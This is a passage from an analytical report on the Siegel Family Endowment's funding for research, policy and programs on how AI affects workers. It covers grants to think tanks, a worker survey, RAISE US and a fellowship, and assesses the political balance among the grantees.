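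Knight's argument for joining was that technology often advances without any discussion of its possible harms or of the good it could do but doesn't. Siegel Family Endowment's *Siegel Announces Partnership with New National Science Foundation Program* describes a $16 million program. NSF reported that the first awards totaled over $18 million for 44 teams.

According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, 21 teams received up to $300,000 each to develop larger proposals, nine received $75,000 each to hold workshops, and 14 with more mature projects received up to $1.5 million each. Fourteen grants at the full amount would come to $21 million, more than the entire $18 million, so some of these teams must have received less. Their projects dealt with AI, biotechnology or the prevention of natural and human-made disasters, so only part of the $18 million was for AI.

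The National Science Foundation chose the teams, so these awards, like Humanity AI's, are not the endowment's own grants. The endowment's contribution is hard to find because its grantee list does not include the agency. The endowment described the program as building on the Public Interest Technology Infrastructure Fund, which it leads with Ford, and may have paid its share through that fund. If so, the money is already part of the New Venture Fund grants. The agency has since archived the call for proposals.

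## Grants for research on AI and work

Siegel Family Endowment gives a more specific reason for its grants on AI and work than for its policy grants. AI affects the content of a job (the tasks a person does) and its context (how the employer hires, manages and monitors people, and what the job is like for them). The endowment says research on the subject is growing but the effects on workers remain "largely unknown."

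In a call center, the content of an agent's job changes if a chatbot starts answering the simple questions or drafting replies for the agent to correct. The context changes if software chooses which applicants get an interview, sets the shifts and scores every call for tone, even when the agent still answers the same questions. A forecast of how many jobs AI will replace covers only content, so it would miss the scoring and the shifts.

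Grants to study or influence how AI affects workers are smaller than the largest grants under the Workforce label, which go to job training and rural development. The sums below come from Siegel Family Endowment's published grantee list, except for the RAISE US payment, which is on its list for the first half of 2026.

| Grantee | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Center for Equitable Growth | $1 million (2018–2020), three of $250,000 (2021–2024), $500,000 (2024–2026) | $2.25 million |
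| Center for American Progress | $500,000 (2017–2020), $250,000 (2021–2022), $600,000 (2022–2023), $500,000 (2024–2026) | $1.85 million |
| RAISE US | $1 million (2026) | $1 million |
| Jobs for the Future | $400,000 (2022–2024), $500,000 (2025–2026) | $900,000 |
| MIT Work of the Future Initiative | $375,000 (2024–2026) | $375,000 |
| Economic Policy Institute | $300,000 (2024–2026) | $300,000 |
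| Harvard Center for Labor and a Just Economy | $300,000 (2025–2027) | $300,000 |
| AFL-CIO Tech Institute | $100,000 (2024–2025) | $100,000 |
| **Total** | | **$7.08 million** |

About half of this money, $3.6 million, is clearly connected to AI. It consists of the RAISE US payment and the latest grant to each of the other seven organizations. The grantee list gives no purpose for the older grants, and the earliest began in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Data & Society's latest grant, also for work on AI and jobs, would add $600,000.

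### Economic research

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth is a think tank that gives some of its money to academic researchers it chooses. Siegel Family Endowment has supported it at $250,000 a year since 2021, with the latest grant spread over two years. The endowment said in December 2024 that Equitable Growth would use the new grant to fund individual researchers who study how AI might affect workers and their working environment.

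The Real-Time Population Survey, the first nationally representative survey to track how American workers use generative AI, is the study most clearly linked to this money. According to the endowment's 2025 review, Equitable Growth announced the funding "with Siegel support." Equitable Growth's *Tracking Generative AI Adoption at Work* lists the grant as $80,000 and explains that no government survey collects this information from individual workers. The Russell Sage Foundation, which funds social science, added $40,000.

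Three economists run the study: Adam Blandin of Vanderbilt University, Alexander Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and David Deming of Harvard. They will survey adults aged 18 to 64 three more times, asking who uses generative AI at work, how often, and which tasks it helps with or takes over. They can check their results against the Current Population Survey, the government's much larger survey of employment, and compare the spread of AI with that of earlier technologies. Repeating the survey matters because people are taking up AI so quickly that the results of one round soon go out of date.

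The survey began in April 2020, so the endowment can't take credit for its earlier findings. The questions are mostly about the content of jobs, so the answers could show that accountants use AI every day, but not that their managers use it to monitor them. Data on monitoring would be harder to collect this way because workers don't always know when software is evaluating them.

Equitable Growth announced other projects alongside the survey. In one, Andres Sawicki of the University of Miami and John Newman of the University of Memphis are studying the terms and conditions of more than 100 generative AI firms, looking for clauses that stop users from bringing antitrust claims or competing with the firm. The endowment describes its support as being for research on AI in workplaces, so it may not have funded this project, which is about competition between AI companies.

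MIT's Work of the Future Initiative studies technological change in the workplace, now with a particular focus on generative AI. The endowment also made four earlier Workforce grants to MIT, totaling $950,000. These may have funded the same line of research, but the grantee list gives only the university's name.

### Policy and law

In 2024, the endowment gave grants to the Economic Policy Institute and the Center for American Progress to work on evidence-based policies for AI's effects on employment. The endowment's 2025 review also lists Harvard researchers among those it supports to study workplace AI, which is consistent with its grant to Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy.

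The table leaves out the Center for American Progress's 2025 Chairman's Initiative grant and the $1 million that Siegel Family Endowment scheduled for 2026, because neither has a published purpose. The $1 million is twice either of the center's known commitments at the time, so at least part of it is probably new money.

The Economic Policy Institute, a labor-backed group, is much more concerned about working conditions and employers' power than about job losses from AI. *The pressing threat to workers isn’t AI, it’s unbalanced employer power* argues that AI, like most earlier technologies, is unlikely to threaten wages and employment directly. The institute blames slow wage growth on employers' power over workers, which it traces to political choices such as letting the federal minimum wage lose value. In a second report, which it summarizes in *In the age of AI, new report explains how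 policymakers can empower*, the institute calls mass joblessness highly unlikely but links workplace AI to discrimination and unsafe conditions.

The institute's argument about jobs assumes that AI will affect the labor market much as earlier technologies did, but people disagree about whether it will. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, which Equitable Growth published in November 2026, treats the speed and scale of job losses as uncertain and argues that the government should help workers now anyway. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for stronger unemployment insurance because it helps people who lose a job for any reason, so the proposal would still make sense if the institute turned out to be wrong about AI.

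These papers have a much weaker link to the endowment than the survey does. The endowment funds both organizations to work on AI and employment, and both have published on the subject, but the money for any particular paper could have come from elsewhere. The Economic Policy Institute's *Describing EPI* shows that foundations supplied 78 percent of the institute's funding in 2024, and the endowment is only one of those foundations.

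### Worker voice and practice

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute develops educational tools and policy analysis so that workers' knowledge can influence the technology they use. The endowment's grantee list includes $100,000 for "The Tech Institute," which is almost certainly the same body, because the endowment announced a grant to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute in December 2024 and no other entry on the list fits. The endowment named it as a grantee again in November 2026, without giving an amount. The 2024 grant is the smallest in the table, even though bringing workers into decisions about technology is one of the endowment's favorite themes.

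Jobs for the Future, a nonprofit that works on training and employment, received $500,000 for 2025–2026. With the endowment's support, it started a six-month program for entrepreneurs who build AI products for workers. The entrepreneurs learn about sales, operations and raising capital, and are expected to develop their products with feedback from workers. Jobs for the Future was still choosing the first group in late 2025. Alex Swartsel, who helps lead the program, acknowledged that some of the products could displace the workers they are designed for.

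A more basic weakness may be that the program treats workers as customers, when employers usually buy workplace software. A worker can help make a scheduling tool easier to use and still have no say in how a manager uses it.

Data & Society's *Last Place in the AI-First Economy* (2026) similarly criticizes this general approach, arguing that including workers' perspectives in design, without any assurance that workers will benefit, accomplishes less than policy and advocacy aimed at economic justice. The report examines how power and ideology influence the adoption of AI at work and identifies several trajectories, including "weaponized efficiency" and the erosion of occupations. It came out during Data & Society's current grant from the endowment and covers the same subject, so the grant may well have supported it. If so, the endowment is funding both a program of worker-informed design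 and a critique of relying on such programs, which is sensible when a funder doesn't know which approach works.

#### RAISE US

RAISE US is a new national organization that helps states and employers prepare workers for an economy with more AI. Gina Raimondo, a Democrat and former US commerce secretary, is its chief executive. She founded it with Eric Holcomb, a Republican and former governor of Indiana.

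Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) names 30 companies and philanthropies behind the group's June launch, including Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, but not the endowment. By late October, new money from Apple, AT&T, the Bezos family, Google and Walmart had brought total commitments to over $735 million, Allen (2026) reported in *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce*. The endowment's $1 million would be about 0.14 percent of that total.

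The first pilots are in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. RAISE US plans to test wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job, and incentives for companies to retrain workers instead of laying them off. It is also supporting an AI career guidance service in Arkansas and a program in Maryland that helps displaced workers start businesses.

Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026) cites a study of 23 million participants in federal workforce programs, which found that retraining rarely moved people into jobs less exposed to automation. The wage insurance pilots are therefore more interesting than the training pilots, because wage insurance can help people even when their next job is no less exposed to automation.

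Another concern is that companies selling AI are helping to pay for the response to the job losses it may cause. RAISE US takes no corporate money for its Policy Lab, which studies what works and recommends policies. This lessens the concern, but employers help design the pilots, so they can still influence which ideas get tested. Foundation money like the endowment's could pay for the lab, though the endowment hasn't said what its $1 million is for.

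### The Siegel Research Fellowship

The endowment also supports individual researchers through the Siegel Research Fellowship. Fellows work at host organizations on questions that interest the endowment, which brings them together to compare ideas across disciplines. The grantee list has no separate entry for the fellowship, so its cost is unclear.

Siegel Family Endowment announced twelve fellows for 2025–2026, two fewer than the year before. All of their host organizations are also grantees. The fellows' subjects include AI evaluation, labor law, social media and cooperative ownership. Four fellows are at organizations with grants for AI and work: Chiara Chanoi at Equitable Growth, Aurelia Glass at the Center for American Progress, Alexandra Mateescu in Data & Society's Labor Futures Initiative and Ben Zipperer at the Economic Policy Institute. Mateescu and Zipperer were also fellows the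 year before.

The endowment also has in-house fellows. One of them, the labor economist Owen Davis, wrote *We Need Better Data on Workplace AI*, an article published by the endowment. The Real-Time Population Survey is meant to provide such data. In January 2025, Davis and Joshua Elder presented on AI and the future of work to a group of New York workforce funders. The fellowship therefore gives the endowment both research and expertise it can use with other funders.

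### Political balance

The endowment's money for AI and work goes to unions and left-leaning think tanks as well as academic economists. The latest grants in the table total $2.1 million, excluding those to Jobs for the Future and RAISE US, which mainly run programs. The Economic Policy Institute, the Center for American Progress and the AFL-CIO institute received 43 percent of that amount, Equitable Growth and MIT received 42 percent, and Harvard received the rest.

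There are reasons to worry that this affects the research. The Economic Policy Institute and the Center for American Progress have issued joint recommendations on AI with the Congressional Progressive Caucus Center and the National Employment Law Project. The Economic Policy Institute's *Worker-centered policy recommendations in an era of AI* starts from the view that employers have too much power over workers. Siegel Family Endowment's *Work* similarly describes new technologies as often worsening "longstanding inequalities and power imbalances." When a funder and its grantees already agree on the problem, they may be slow to look for evidence against it. For example, researchers might struggle to find a sponsor among them for a study of whether monitoring makes warehouses safer.

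However, employers and AI companies can pay for their own research and already know how their systems work, while workers have neither advantage. Unions can also reach people whom an outside economist would struggle to find. The survey's methods offer some protection against bias, since other researchers can compare its results with government data. The grantees also don't all agree. The Economic Policy Institute thinks mass joblessness is highly unlikely, whereas RAISE US was founded to prepare for serious disruption, and its partners include two Republican governors and the Business Roundtable.

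The worry seems fairly weak for the survey and stronger for the policy papers. The grantees disagree about how much damage AI will do, but most favor giving workers more support, more power, or both. The endowment could test this shared view cheaply by paying an economist who doubts these remedies to evaluate one of the RAISE US pilots.
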